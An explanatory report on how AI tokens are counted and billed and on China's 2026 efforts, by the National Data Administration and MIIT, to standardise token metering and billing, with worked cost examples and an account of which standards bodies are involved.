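# China's standards for measuring and billing AI tokens

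## What is an AI token, and how does it become a bill?

An AI token is a small piece of text, image or sound that a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes in or puts out. Most companies that sell access to these models charge by the token, roughly as a power company charges by the kilowatt-hour. Average daily use in China rose from about 100 billion tokens at the beginning of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Zhu's *China to Advance High-Quality Development of Token Economy, NDA Director Says*, which cites the National Data Administration (NDA), the government agency for data policy. Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) reported that daily use had passed 500 trillion by June.

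Each seller counts and charges for tokens by its own rules, and two Chinese authorities now want common rules. In November 2026 the NDA promised better standards for measuring and billing tokens (*ciyuan*, 词元, in official Chinese since March). In December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses telecom businesses, published a notice on how data-centre businesses bill, including how they count tokens. Both initiatives concern the steps that turn a piece of text into a charge in yuan.

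### How a tokenizer splits text

A language model calculates with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces and looks up each piece's number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The pieces are mostly larger than letters and often smaller than words. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, a teaching page built around Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, explains that a list of whole words would need millions of entries to cover names, typing errors and invented words. It adds that using single letters would make every text five to ten times longer for the model, which would increase the computing work.

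Most developers build their list of tokens with a method called byte pair encoding, which Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes for Alibaba's models. The list starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. Developers then find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, add the merged pair to the list as a new piece, and repeat until the list reaches the size they want. Qwen's vocabulary had 151,646 entries, according to *核心概念*, the Chinese version of *Key Concepts*, and the later Qwen3.5 has about 248,000. The method gives frequent strings their own entries and splits rare ones into several pieces. Because the single bytes stay in the list, the tokenizer can split any text.

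Qwen's documentation splits the English word "tokenization", with the space before it, into " token" and "ization", so the space belongs to the first piece. For Chinese, *模型token计算说明*, a help page from the search and cloud company Baidu, uses the phrase 开源模型token计算说明 ("explanation of token calculation for open-source models"). The tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese developer, turns this phrase into five tokens, consistent with a split into 开源 (open-source), 模型 (model), token, 计算 (calculation) and 说明 (explanation). The tokenizer of Baidu's own ERNIE 4.5 also produces five tokens, but with different ID numbers because each vocabulary has its own numbering.

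CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, warns customers that different models may split the same text differently and so produce different token counts. The count also depends on the language. With the Qwen3.5 tokenizer, "The cat sat on the mat" is six tokens, its Chinese equivalent 猫坐在垫子上 is four, and the Spanish and Hindi versions are nine each.

Developers publish rules of thumb for estimating token counts. Qwen's is 1.5 to 1.8 Chinese characters per token, or 3 to 4 English characters. DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算* puts a Chinese character at about 0.6 of a token, and *Pricing Overview*, from the smaller Chinese developer StepFun, gives about 1.6 characters per token. By all three estimates, a Chinese text of 1,000 characters would come to around 600 tokens. In May, People's Daily (2026) told the general public that a character takes one to two tokens, which would make the same text 1,000 to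 2,000 tokens. That ratio may suit a tokenizer with few Chinese entries, but a customer of these developers who budgeted by it would expect a bill roughly two to three times too high. DeepSeek tells customers that its own ratio is approximate and that the count returned with each answer is the one that applies.

Pictures and sound contain no letters to merge, so the provider sets a rule for converting them into tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* sets 258 tokens for an image of up to 384 pixels on each side. Google divides larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels and counts 258 tokens for each tile. It counts 32 tokens for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video, so a minute of speech comes to 1,920 tokens and a minute of video to 15,780. StepFun charges a flat 400 tokens for any image, so its count for a small photograph is 55% higher than Google's, though both counts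 are correct under the companies' own rules.

### The kinds of token

Providers sort tokens into kinds because the kinds take different amounts of computing. Input tokens are everything the customer's software sends to the model, and output tokens are everything the model generates. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* also distinguishes a subtype of each. Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has processed before and can reuse, usually at a lower price. Reasoning tokens are output tokens that the model generates while working towards its answer. OpenAI does not show them as part of the answer, but bills them as output.

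Input includes more than the words a user types. In Baidu's example, a user asks a small Qwen model, in thirteen Chinese characters, for the current weather in Shanghai and Beijing. The question is seven tokens, but the software also sends a description of a weather-lookup tool, instructions for calling that tool, and markers that separate the speakers' turns. The whole request comes to 181 input tokens, of which the question is less than 4%. Baidu confirms that this total matches the count the model service returns.

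Output usually costs more per token than input. The model can process the whole input in parallel, but it has to produce output one token at a time, with a further round of calculation for each, Luo Yi, a vice-president of the Chinese AI company Intellifusion, explained in *Token账单迷雾*, a July 2026 article on token bills from the technology news site Leiphone. Reasoning adds to the more expensive output, and this hidden working can run to more than ten thousand tokens. Caching saves money on the cheaper input. If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the intermediate results it stored instead of processing that text again.

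Sellers differ in which kinds of tokens they price separately. Tencent Cloud's *Billing Mode* lists input, output and cached input, plus a separate price for reasoning on some models. Kimi, the model service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also charges for putting text into the cache on its K3 models, with separate rates for five-minute and one-hour storage.

### From a count to a charge

The billing formula is the same almost everywhere:

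charge = the sum, over all kinds of token, of (number of tokens × unit price)

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives the shortest version of the billing formula, which multiplies the number of tokens by the price, with separate prices for cached input, new input and output. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, so the result must be divided by a million. Tencent Cloud's *Personal Token Plan Credit Deduction Rules* gives the full sum for a subscription plan, using coefficients instead of prices.

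In an invented example, a provider bills a single call at 2 yuan per million new input tokens, 0.2 yuan per million cached tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens.

| Kind of token | Number | Invented price per million (yuan) | Charge (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| Cached input | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| Output | 1,500 | 8 | 0.0120 |
| Total | 7,500 | | 0.0168 |

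The call costs 0.0168 yuan, so a million such calls cost 16,800 yuan. Cached tokens make up more than half of the token count but less than 5% of the charge, while output tokens make up a fifth of the count and 71% of the charge. If 1,000 of the 1,500 output tokens were reasoning, the customer would pay for all 1,500 but see only 500 tokens of text.

The prices are made up, but their order is realistic. DeepSeek lists off-peak prices for its V4 Pro model of $0.022 per million cached input tokens, $0.66 per million new input tokens and $1.98 per million output tokens. Because a cached input token costs a thirtieth as much as a new one, whether the provider treats a token as cached can affect the input charge more than the exact number of tokens does.

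### Why a conversation costs more than it seems to

Each time a user asks a new question in a chat, the provider usually bills for the whole conversation again, not just the new question. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* calls its service "stateless", meaning that the server keeps no record of earlier requests, so the customer's software has to send the entire history with every new question. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-turn conversations* describes the Qwen service the same way. OpenAI can store the history on its servers, but still bills all the earlier input again at each turn.

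CloudBase's *Multi-turn Conversation*, a guide for software developers, lists the messages sent in each request. The first request contains one message. The second contains three (the first question, its answer, and the new question), and the third contains five.

Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a question of 300 tokens and an answer of 200. The first request has 300 input tokens. The second has 300 + 200 + 300 = 800, the third has 1,300, and each later request is 500 larger than the one before, up to 4,800 for the tenth. The ten requests total 25,500 input tokens, though the user typed only 3,000.

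The general rule for *n* turns, with questions of *q* tokens and answers of *a* tokens, is

input tokens = *q* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

which here gives 300 × 55 + 200 × 45. The total grows with the square of the number of turns. Twenty turns of the same size would come to 101,000 input tokens, about four times as many for a conversation twice as long. The example is also on the low side, because it leaves out tool descriptions and standing instructions like those in Baidu's weather request, which many applications send again at every turn.

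The cost of resending the conversation history depends on caching. At the invented prices and without caching, the ten-turn conversation costs 0.051 yuan for input and 0.016 yuan for the 2,000 output tokens, a total of 0.067 yuan. If the provider treats all of the repeated history as cached, only the 3,000 typed tokens count as new, and the total falls to 0.0265 yuan. The input count is 25,500 tokens in both cases. Customers can also shorten what they send. Alibaba Cloud suggests cutting old messages, summarising them, or retrieving only the relevant ones.

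MIIT's December notice on billing by data-centre businesses, *工业和信息化部办公厅关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知* (2026), describes complex multi-turn conversations as a typical case where token billing easily leads to disputes.

### Metering, billing and price setting

A bill depends on three separate activities, and different people can make mistakes in each. Metering is counting how many tokens of each kind a customer has used. Billing is turning that count into a charge using a price list and its rules. Price setting is deciding what goes on the price list. News reports on China's plans tend to group different activities together. Xinhua describes the token as a unit for measuring, settling and tracking AI use, and Zhu lists metering, billing and statistics in a single phrase.

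The call that cost 0.0168 yuan could have cost more for three different reasons. If the meter overcounts the output tokens by 10%, the charge rises to 0.018 yuan. If the meter is right but the billing system charges the 4,000 cached tokens at the price of new input, the customer pays 0.024 yuan, 43% too much. If the seller raises the output price from 8 yuan to 10, the charge is 0.0198 yuan, even though the count and the calculation are correct. A customer who sees only the total cannot tell which of these happened.

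Billing rules can lead to surprising charges even when the token count is accurate. When a user stops an answer halfway, Tencent Cloud also charges for tokens that its servers had generated but not yet delivered. DeepSeek charges twice as much for the same number of tokens on weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time as it does at other times.

MIIT treats the three separately. In its notice, it asks companies to count the tokens in model calls accurately (metering) and to make their billing systems match their published tariffs (billing). MIIT's explanation of the notice, *《关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知》政策解读* (2026), also lists standardising billing rules and checking token usage as separate tasks for the ministry's pilot projects.

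The ministry relies on technical standards for the methods of counting and checking. A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out common definitions, requirements or test methods so that different companies' products and measurements can be compared. Companies generally follow one by choice, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The series that MIIT cites in the notice contains technical requirements and test methods for data-centre billing. The ministry sets no token prices there, and sellers remain free to adjust their own, as DeepSeek reserves the right to do.

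## What did China announce in November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, spoke about tokens at the opening of the World Computing Conference in Changsha, Hunan. The provincial government hosted the industry event in 2025, according to its report *2025 World Computing Conference Opens in Changsha* (2025). Liu described three developments in the token business and listed the NDA's next steps, including better standards for metering and billing.

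News outlets published a one-paragraph summary of the speech the next afternoon. TMTPost, a technology news site, credits it to the NDA's official social media account, while National Business Daily and Yicai credit another newspaper, Securities Times. The wording is almost identical in all three, so they amount to one source, probably the NDA itself. Liu may have said more about tokens than the summary includes.

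### Liu's three observations

Liu claimed that tokens connect computing power, models and data, so that value can pass from one to the next. He called the token a "value anchor" of the digital economy and said it makes the value of data visible.

Liu said an industry was beginning to form around the production, circulation and consumption of tokens. He said token factories, the sites and services that sell tokens instead of renting out machines, were spreading fast. He described them as a new way of organising the industry because they combine rented computing power, models and data in one service.

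The last observation was about data. A hospital group or a manufacturer may hold a large dataset about its field. Developers can train a model on it, and customers then pay for the model's answers. According to Liu, this turns the dataset into a service that a seller can measure and deliver, which creates a new way to earn money from data.

Liu described this service as "measured in tokens, priced by call" (以词元计量、按调用计价). A call is a single request to a model. Read literally, the phrase does not match the usual billing formula, which ignores the number of calls. In the ten-turn conversation worked out earlier, the last request had sixteen times as many input tokens as the first, but a flat price per call would make them cost the same. Liu probably meant only that customers pay for what they use, but a billing standard would have to be more exact.

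All three observations are favourable. The summary doesn't mention billing errors, disputes or customer complaints, so it gives no reason why the standards need improving.

### What the NDA promised

The next steps take up a single sentence with five verbs, and the NDA is the subject of all of them.

| Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 拓展, expand | the uses of token services |
| 健全, improve or complete | standards for token metering and billing, quality testing "and so on" |
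| 引导, guide | the industry, towards orderly development |
| 避免, avoid | low-quality duplicate building |
| 构建, build | a digital economy with data as its key factor |

Officials normally use 健全 for a system that already exists at least in part, which fits the situation in November. China Daily reported that draft national standards from April already defined "token" alongside other data terms, but a definition doesn't specify how a company should count tokens or charge for them.

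The promise about quality testing is the hardest to interpret. "Quality" could mean how accurate a model's answers are, how fast the service is, or whether customers get the model they paid for. Beijing's city government had offered one possible definition in September. According to the trade site Qianjia, its measures for grading token factories include output speed, the delay before the first token, the share of input that comes from the cache, and energy efficiency. None of these shows whether a model's answers are good.

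In Liu's speech, the NDA promised to work on token standards, but the speech does not establish that MIIT or anyone else will work under its direction. The common English summary that the NDA "will lead" the work therefore slightly overstates its role. Chinese officials have a standard verb for being the lead agency, 牵头, which does not appear in the text. The speech does use 引导, which means "to guide", but it says the NDA will guide the industry, not other ministries. By contrast, the April draft of the NDA's plan for datasets, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), explicitly gives the NDA "the overall coordination role".

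Liu's promise that the NDA would "resolutely" avoid duplicate building is weaker than a ban. The NDA used the phrase "strictly prohibit" (严禁) for the illegal collection of sensitive data in the final version of the dataset plan, *关于推进行业高质量数据集建设行动的实施方案* (2026). In Changsha, Liu did not define low quality or duplication, and he named no consequence for a local government that builds anyway.

The summary also contains no deadline, pricing rule, penalty or title of a planned document. It leaves open whether the standards will be voluntary or compulsory. As of 21 November, it did not require companies to change their bills.

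### What the NDA can do

China created the NDA in a 2023 government reform and placed it under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Liu sits on the commission's Party leadership group. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *National Data Administration*, the agency's main tasks are coordinating data infrastructure and the sharing and use of data, carrying out the national big data strategy, and "regulating the digital economy".

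In 2026 the NDA dealt with tokens through plans, pilot projects, statistics and standards. None of its statements on tokens involved a licence, an inspection or a fine, so the word "regulating" suggests more power than the NDA has used over them. MIIT, by contrast, licenses the businesses whose billing it wants to correct.

An agency without such powers can still give a standard some force, as the dataset plan shows. The April draft called in general terms for applying standards and checking that they work. In the June version, the NDA added that industrial policy, government procurement and tenders should cite the standards, and that inspection and testing should help enforce them. A supplier that wants public contracts then has a strong reason to comply, even if no law requires it. The NDA may well take the same approach to tokens, but Liu mentioned none of these methods in Changsha.

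### Why a data agency took up tokens

The NDA is interested in tokens because its main task is to turn data into something that companies can price and trade.

That task is fairly new. *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recounts how the Chinese authorities limited private companies' freedom to collect and use data in the early 2020s. The commission, which advises the US Congress, now describes China as the world leader in commercialising data and treating it as an asset.

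Data is hard to sell. A buyer cannot easily judge a dataset before using it, anyone who has it can copy it, and its worth depends on what the buyer does with it. The market was still small in mid-2025. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) put the total value of data trades, spurred by demand for AI training, at nearly 4 billion yuan ($552 million). Sales of AI services were growing much faster. Liu said in March 2026 that some model companies had recently earned more in 20 days than in the whole of 2025, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. If data owners could get a share of that income, the NDA could use the market for AI services to develop the market for data.

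Wang Jinqiao, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told the state broadcaster CCTV in June that users could pay according to how much a model consumes, how well it performs or how much the data contributes, instead of buying a dataset outright. Each time an AI agent draws on a scientific dataset, for example, it leaves a record. The data owner, the model developer and the company that runs the application could then divide the income based on those records.

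This argument has a gap because a token meter records how much text passes through a model, not where the value of the answer came from. If a model uses 5,000 tokens to answer a medical question, the meter shows 5,000 whether the hospital's dataset settled the answer or made no difference. To pay the hospital fairly, the parties would need a separate rule for measuring its contribution, and neither the June plan nor the Changsha summary contains one. Better metering would help bill the customer correctly but would solve only part of the NDA's problem.

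The NDA also has a more practical interest in having companies count tokens the same way, because it publishes a national total. It oversees work on a national computing network as well as on data, and Liu was already using token counts to measure AI growth at a government press conference in August 2025, TechNode reported.

### From a name to a billing standard

In March 2026, at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and business leaders in Beijing, Liu announced that *ciyuan* would be the official Chinese word for "token". He also called the token "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand", in the World Internet Conference's translation.

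A settlement unit is the unit in which a buyer and a seller work out what one owes the other. Liu added that tokens were "measurable, priceable, and tradable", as Shijie Wang reports in *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Companies already measure and price tokens, so the most ambitious claim is that tokens are tradable. To trade them as a commodity, buyers would need to treat one seller's tokens as equivalent to another's, but sellers split text into tokens differently.

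The new name, *ciyuan*, can simply mean "word unit", because its second character, 元, can mean a basic unit, as in 单元, the ordinary Chinese word for "unit". 元 is also the character for the yuan, so some foreign readers took the name as a reference to currency. Semafor's *China names AI tokens after the yuan* linked the choice to China's efforts to counter the US dollar. Liu's phrase about settlement does not mean that tokens are money, because customers still pay their token bills in yuan.

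In April, officials at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou described a "token economy", according to a report on the Fujian government's website. The NDA held a symposium on the subject on 22 May. Zhu reported that it was meant to bring the development of the token economy into the NDA's work framework, and Liu spoke of "high-quality development". China's three big state-owned telecom carriers had already begun selling token packages, much like mobile data plans, in the week before the symposium.

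The dataset plan followed on 8 June. The NDA addressed it to provincial data departments and set goals for the end of 2028. Most of the plan covers how to collect, label and test data for AI. Tokens appear only in the part on earning money from datasets, where the NDA wants to "explore" a value system based on tokens, along with new kinds of trade such as token trading. The NDA wants data to have a value that people can quantify and price.

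Shijie Wang calls this wording "tentative but significant". It is tentative because "explore" implies that officials have not yet decided how to proceed, and the plan does not explain what token trading would be, who could take part or how a token would express the value of a dataset. Still, a small change between April and June suggests that the idea was growing. In CSET's translation of the April draft, the NDA wanted a value system for datasets, while the June text has one for data in general.

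The NDA was still promoting tokens at a press conference on 28 July, where it encouraged new business models that use them and again mentioned token trading, according to Economic Information Daily. The agency had declared 2026 the year for "releasing the value of data", and tokens fitted that theme.

Liu gave more detail at the end of August, at the China International Big Data Industry Expo in Guiyang. He said the NDA would study two ways of charging, which Yicai gives as 词元增值订阅 and 按效付费. The second term means payment by result, but the first is less clear. CCPIT's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026) translates it as subscriptions tied to the value that tokens generate, but the term could equally mean a subscription with extra services.

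Payment by result is hard to reconcile with using the token as the unit of settlement. If a company pays an AI service 10 yuan for each customer complaint it resolves, the charge is the same whether the service uses 20,000 tokens or 200,000. The token count affects the seller's costs but not what the customer owes. Liu was promoting the token as the unit of settlement while also looking at a model that does without it. A market can use both, but this suggests that the NDA had not chosen the token as the only basis for charging.

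The first sign of a more regulatory approach also came in Guiyang. Xing (2026) reports in the newspaper China City News that Liu saw both opportunities and challenges in tokens and named four areas for further work. Three were promotional: getting more value out of data, building up the industry, and finding business models and uses. The fourth was improving the rules for tokens so that they develop in a safe and orderly way, though Liu asked only for research and discussion on this too.

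In October, another official, Wang Jiandong, had been more critical. Wang, a deputy department head at the State Information Center, a government research body, wrote in the newspaper Economic Daily that problems of standards, trust and value still had to be solved before the token could serve as a general measure for the AI economy. Qianjia reported that he warned against simply renaming old computing centres "token factories" and against treating token use as proof of real results. Liu's remarks on standards and duplicate building came five weeks later. It is unclear whether the article influenced them, but the concern was already public.

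The wording moved towards regulation, though less than a comparison of March and November alone would suggest. In March Liu described what a token was. In November he promised standards for counting tokens, billing for them and testing their quality, and warned about wasteful building. But the first item on his November list was still to expand the use of token services, and the warning was not entirely new for the NDA. The April draft of its dataset plan contained a similar warning about data-labelling zones, which the NDA left out of the corresponding passage in June.

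In June, Shijie Wang suggested that oversight of token pricing might be next on the agenda. The narrower promise in November concerned how companies count tokens and bill for them, and Liu said nothing about how much they may charge.

News reports up to 5 December show no further NDA measure on tokens. MIIT took the next official step on 4 December, when it published its notice on data-centre billing. The notice is dated 24 September, eight weeks before Liu's speech in Changsha, so it was not a response to that speech.

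## Who writes the standards, and who gains from them?

By 5 December 2026, China had not published a national standard, or a draft of one, for metering tokens, billing for them or testing their quality. Several bodies had done related work, including a draft definition of "token" and some speed benchmarks. MIIT had separate standards for data-centre billing. If the NDA keeps the promise Liu made in Changsha, the new standards will most likely come from TC609, the national technical committee for data standards, which the agency guides.

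### Four kinds of standard

China's Standardization Law classifies standards by who issues them and whether companies must follow them. Four kinds matter most for tokens, though the law also recognises local standards and companies' own.

| Kind | Who issues it | Do companies have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national | Central government | Yes |
| Recommended national | The national standards authority | Only if another rule, a contract or a tender requires it |
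| Industry | A ministry, for its own field | Only if another rule, a contract or a tender requires it |
| Group | An industry association, chamber of commerce or alliance | Only if they choose to or agree to in a contract |

A company may not sell a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The law allows these standards only for health, safety, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. A mandatory standard for token billing would have to come under the last of these, and Liu did not ask for one.

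Group standards are meant for industries that change quickly. New technologies often start with a group standard, which can later become an industry or national one, according to *从“指南”到“规范”* (2026) by the state broadcaster CCTV. Chinese groups had published more than 131,000 of them by the end of August. Some were poor, and in a trial in five provinces and cities, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) cancelled 6,671 that broke the rules.

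In October, SAMR approved stricter requirements for group standards that take effect on 1 January 2027. A group standard must not conflict with a mandatory national standard or contain anything that affects fair competition, and at least three member organisations must propose it.

### From project to published standard

A recommended national standard begins as a project that the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of SAMR, has to approve. The SAC approves projects in batches, such as the 499 it approved in October 2025, of which 287 were for new standards and 212 for revisions (国家标准委, 2025). It lists each project's number, time limit, supervising department, responsible committee and drafting organisations. The first project listed, a revised method for valuing e-commerce brands, has a time limit of 16 months, and another, on wheelchair seats, has a limit of 12.

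The drafting organisations then write the text, and the committee publishes it for comment. After revisions and a committee review, SAMR approves the final version and publishes it with a number beginning GB/T. The T marks the standard as recommended.

If the SAC approved a token-billing project in January 2027 and gave it 12 to 16 months, the drafters would finish between January and May 2028. A new standard could well take longer than these two examples, which are both revisions. A token-billing project may already be under way, since the SAC (国家标准委, 2026) approved 299 projects in its fifth batch of 2026 and 548 in its sixth. But neither the NDA nor TC609 has announced one.

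TC609 also has a faster option for urgent needs or subjects still being explored, which is to write "technical documents" that prepare for a standard. By November 2025 it was working on 59 and had issued 26 of them, according to a presentation by the National Technical Committee 609 on Data (2025). The 26 cover data infrastructure, the national computing network, high-quality datasets and "trusted data spaces", which are systems for sharing data under agreed controls. None of these groups is about token billing, but the committee could also write technical documents on it.

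### How a voluntary standard can become binding

In October 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for industrial policies, government procurement and tenders to cite voluntary standards, and for inspection and certification to help put them into practice. The TC609 presentation quotes this as guidance for the committee's work. The NDA's June plan for datasets, which has similar wording on procurement, therefore followed a government-wide policy.

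Such clauses can also affect private customers. If many city governments required bidders to meet a recommended standard on token metering, a seller might have to change its billing system for everyone, because running two systems costs more than running one. China's government procurement market is large, at more than 3 trillion yuan according to Yicai, though only a small part of that can be for AI.

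Certification can have a similar effect if buyers accept only certified sellers. A regulator can also tell the companies it licenses to apply a voluntary standard, as MIIT does for data-centre billing.

In the Jamestown Foundation analysis from June, Shijie Wang predicts that token standards will follow this path and become the benchmarks for government procurement, for certification and for state-owned companies that buy cloud services. The prediction is plausible because the government has already announced the method. In December, however, there was still no token billing standard for a tender to cite.

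### What TC609 has done on tokens

China set up TC609 in October 2024 to write national standards on data. The NDA oversees its daily management, and its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. The two authorities that want to standardise token billing therefore already share some staff and expertise. The committee has 88 members. According to the presentation, the team that preceded the committee included telecom operators, large state-owned companies, government bodies, universities and private companies.

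In April 2026, TC609 asked for comments on drafts of 22 national standards. China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026) reported that the drafts contain Chinese and English names and definitions for terms such as "token", "data value" and "data asset". All 22 are recommended standards from four batches of projects that the SAC approved in 2025, according to a notice on the Shanghai government's data policy page. The notice names only one of them, *Data – Basic terminology*, which is the most likely to define "token".

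China Daily does not give the wording of that definition. China Youth Daily's September article on the token economy, *当“Token”成为价值标尺* (2026), describes a token as the basic "semantic unit" a large model uses to process text. That description would be a poor basis for billing, because a piece such as "ization" has no complete meaning on its own. Even a more precise definition would not make sellers' counts match unless the standard also specified the tokenizer.

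The national committee for scientific terms first issued *ciyuan*, the Chinese name for "token", "for trial use" on 25 March, two days after Liu's speech at the China Development Forum, according to a notice cited in *智能时代的词元经济范式* (Li and Wu, 2026).

The 22 drafts are part of a planned national system of data standards. In September 2024 the NDA, MIIT, the SAC and three other agencies published a guide to the system, *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024). They wanted it to be largely complete by the end of 2026, with more than 30 new or revised national standards. The 22 drafts were still at the comment stage in April, so that deadline looked tight.

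The guide does not mention tokens. Its closest subject is pricing data resources, which covers valuation models, pricing methods, cost accounting and price monitoring. A hospital could use such standards to price its dataset, but they would not help a customer check whether an AI company had charged for the right number of tokens.

Liu set four priorities for TC609 on 18 May 2026, at the opening of its first "Standards Week" of the year. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Sets Four Strategic Priorities for 2026 Data Standardization*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, he wanted to:

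- involve more kinds of organisation in the work
- speed up priority standards already under development, in line with the timetable for data policy
- get more companies to use the finished standards
- turn Chinese technology and practice into international standards.

Working groups then spent four days on 89 standards and 41 technical documents. Liu said tokens and AI agents had made data standards more important, but SESEC mentions no standard for counting or billing tokens.

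The priority on international standards is still an ambition. TC609 could send a proposal to the several committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that work on the same subjects, but no Chinese proposal to them on token metering or billing is publicly documented.

### Work outside the committee

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, has gone further than TC609 in testing token services. In June it launched an assessment of companies that sell tokens through the cloud and said it was researching standards for metering and billing. Chen Ruihao, a manager in its cloud department, said in Xinhua's *梳理运营商的新增“计费单元”——词元* (2026) that CAICT planned to grade tokens, make the costs behind their prices clearer and build agreement on how to price them. Chen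 expected this to lead eventually to binding pricing norms, which is more than Liu promised in November.

By August CAICT had published a performance baseline with more than ten leading companies. The baseline requires at least 55 output tokens per second, a first token within 0.9 seconds, and a request success rate of at least 99.9%. Wang Yuntao (2026), deputy chief engineer of CAICT's AI institute, compares this in *词元该如何定价？* to fitting the token market with a tested taxi meter.

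The comparison is overstated, because none of the three figures shows whether a seller counts tokens correctly. If testers relied on the seller's own count, overcounting would even help the seller pass. For example, a service that produces 50 tokens per second but reports 10% too many would appear to produce 55. Sellers with different tokenizers could also get different scores for delivering the same text at the same speed.

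The benchmark released with Beijing's first token factory likewise measures performance, although the Beijing government hopes it will make industry standards less fragmented.

Provinces and cities have their own plans. Guangdong's draft five-year plan for its communications industry, published in July, encourages the main telecom operators to improve their "token pricing standards" (词元计价标准), according to the Securities Times. The phrase could mean technical standards or clearer price lists, but either way Guangdong would leave the work to companies that sell tokens.

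Qingdao is addressing a different problem, how to divide income among data owners. Workers' Daily's *破解数据交易计费难题，促进数据要素市场流动* (2026) describes how Qingdao Data Group converts records into tokens and multiplies the count by a weight for rarity and importance. Data on a common illness such as high blood pressure might have a weight of 1.2, and data on a rare muscle-wasting disease 3.0. The group then averages the result with an older measure based on data fields.

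If two hospitals each supplied 1,000 tokens, one hospital for each disease, their scores on the token measure alone would be 1,200 and 3,000. The second would get 71% of the income for the same amount of text, so whoever chooses the weights decides how the income is split. This is one company's accounting rule and does not affect what AI customers pay.

### What the market regulator has done

SAMR is responsible for legal measurement, including the units allowed in trade and the testing of instruments such as scales and fuel pumps. It drafted the proposed revision of the Metrology Law (市场监管总局, 2021). It has taken no public step to make the token a legal unit or to test the software that counts tokens. In August, CAICT's Wang Yuntao complained that the token "meter" had not been through any unified verification.

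SAMR did consult that month on a mandatory national standard for the international system of units, which includes the metre and the kilogram. It would apply wherever people use units of measurement, including on product labels and in trade documents. Yicai's report on the draft doesn't mention tokens, which would fit badly in such a standard because a token, unlike a kilogram, varies from seller to seller.

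The regulator still has some influence, since it approves national standards and its officials attended TC609's Standards Week. In May it approved a recommended standard, GB/T 47484—2026, for telecom operators' online shops. Under it, operators should show the price, terms of use and cancellation rules on the same page, and avoid misleading words such as "free" and "unlimited", according to the Securities Times. This could already help people who buy token packages from those shops, though it covers how operators advertise packages and not how they count usage.

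### The case that state-linked companies gain

Shijie Wang argues that Beijing began to define and regulate tokens before a private market had matured, and that state-owned China Telecom is using this early stage to build standards around itself. The market for AI services was no longer new by then, so the argument applies better to the trade in tokens as a commodity, which had barely begun.

China Telecom launched its Token Ecosystem Alliance on 18 May, the same day as its token packages, according to TechNode's *China's three telecom giants race into the AI token economy* (2026). The packages were for households, developers and small businesses, and the alliance brought in partner companies. China Telecom had also introduced its own unit, the "Tianyi Token coin" (天翼Token币), as a common measure for its token business, Xinhua reported.

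A company with its own unit and a group of partners has a head start in setting standards. If the partners adopt its unit, they have a reason to support a national standard that works the same way. Under such a standard, China Telecom would need to change little of its software, while its competitors would have to rewrite theirs or convert every price. China Telecom might also decide how many tokens of each model one coin buys, which would let it influence prices through what looks like a technical decision.

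Some of the evidence supports this. Telecom operators were on the team that preceded TC609, Guangdong wants them to improve pricing standards, and CAICT wrote its baseline with leading companies. Hu Jianbo, the head of China's National Data Development Research Institute, told China Youth Daily that computing providers, model companies and trading platforms were each looking for standard ways to price and trade tokens, based on their own market positions. He didn't present this as a problem, but it probably means they want different standards.

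There is much less evidence that China Telecom has got its way. The alliance has no known token standard, and nobody has shown that a TC609 draft follows its methods. Semafor's *Chinese telecom giants plan to charge for AI tokens* took the official name for tokens as a sign that Beijing wants to shape the rules of the AI economy. That may be right, but it doesn't show which companies the rules will favour.

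Private companies also have a lot of influence. Alibaba Cloud had 46.6% of China's market for large language models sold as an online service, according to market research that Yicai reported in October. Many customers and developers already use its way of counting tokens. TC609 could hardly write a workable standard without companies like Alibaba, so the standards may benefit large companies in general, not only those with links to the state.

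The new rules for group standards would do little to stop the alliance from writing one. Three members would have to propose the text, which should be easy to arrange. The ban on content that affects fair competition matters more, but SAMR would have to enforce it, and a technical choice that benefits one company can look neutral in the text.

### The case that small buyers and new sellers gain

Large customers can negotiate better terms or employ engineers to check their bills, while small ones mostly have to accept the seller's figures. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily (*统一计量口径守护AI消费权益*, 2026) that customers can't know beforehand how many tokens a task will use and can hardly compare two packages by token count alone.

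Customers already have some protection. Zhang says that they can ask for a detailed record of their use, and can complain to the market regulator, seek arbitration or sue if the seller refuses. If a company withholds records without good reason, a court can also hold that against it under China's rules of evidence. But a complete record doesn't settle whether the company's counting rule was fair. A common standard would give the regulator or the court something to compare that rule with.

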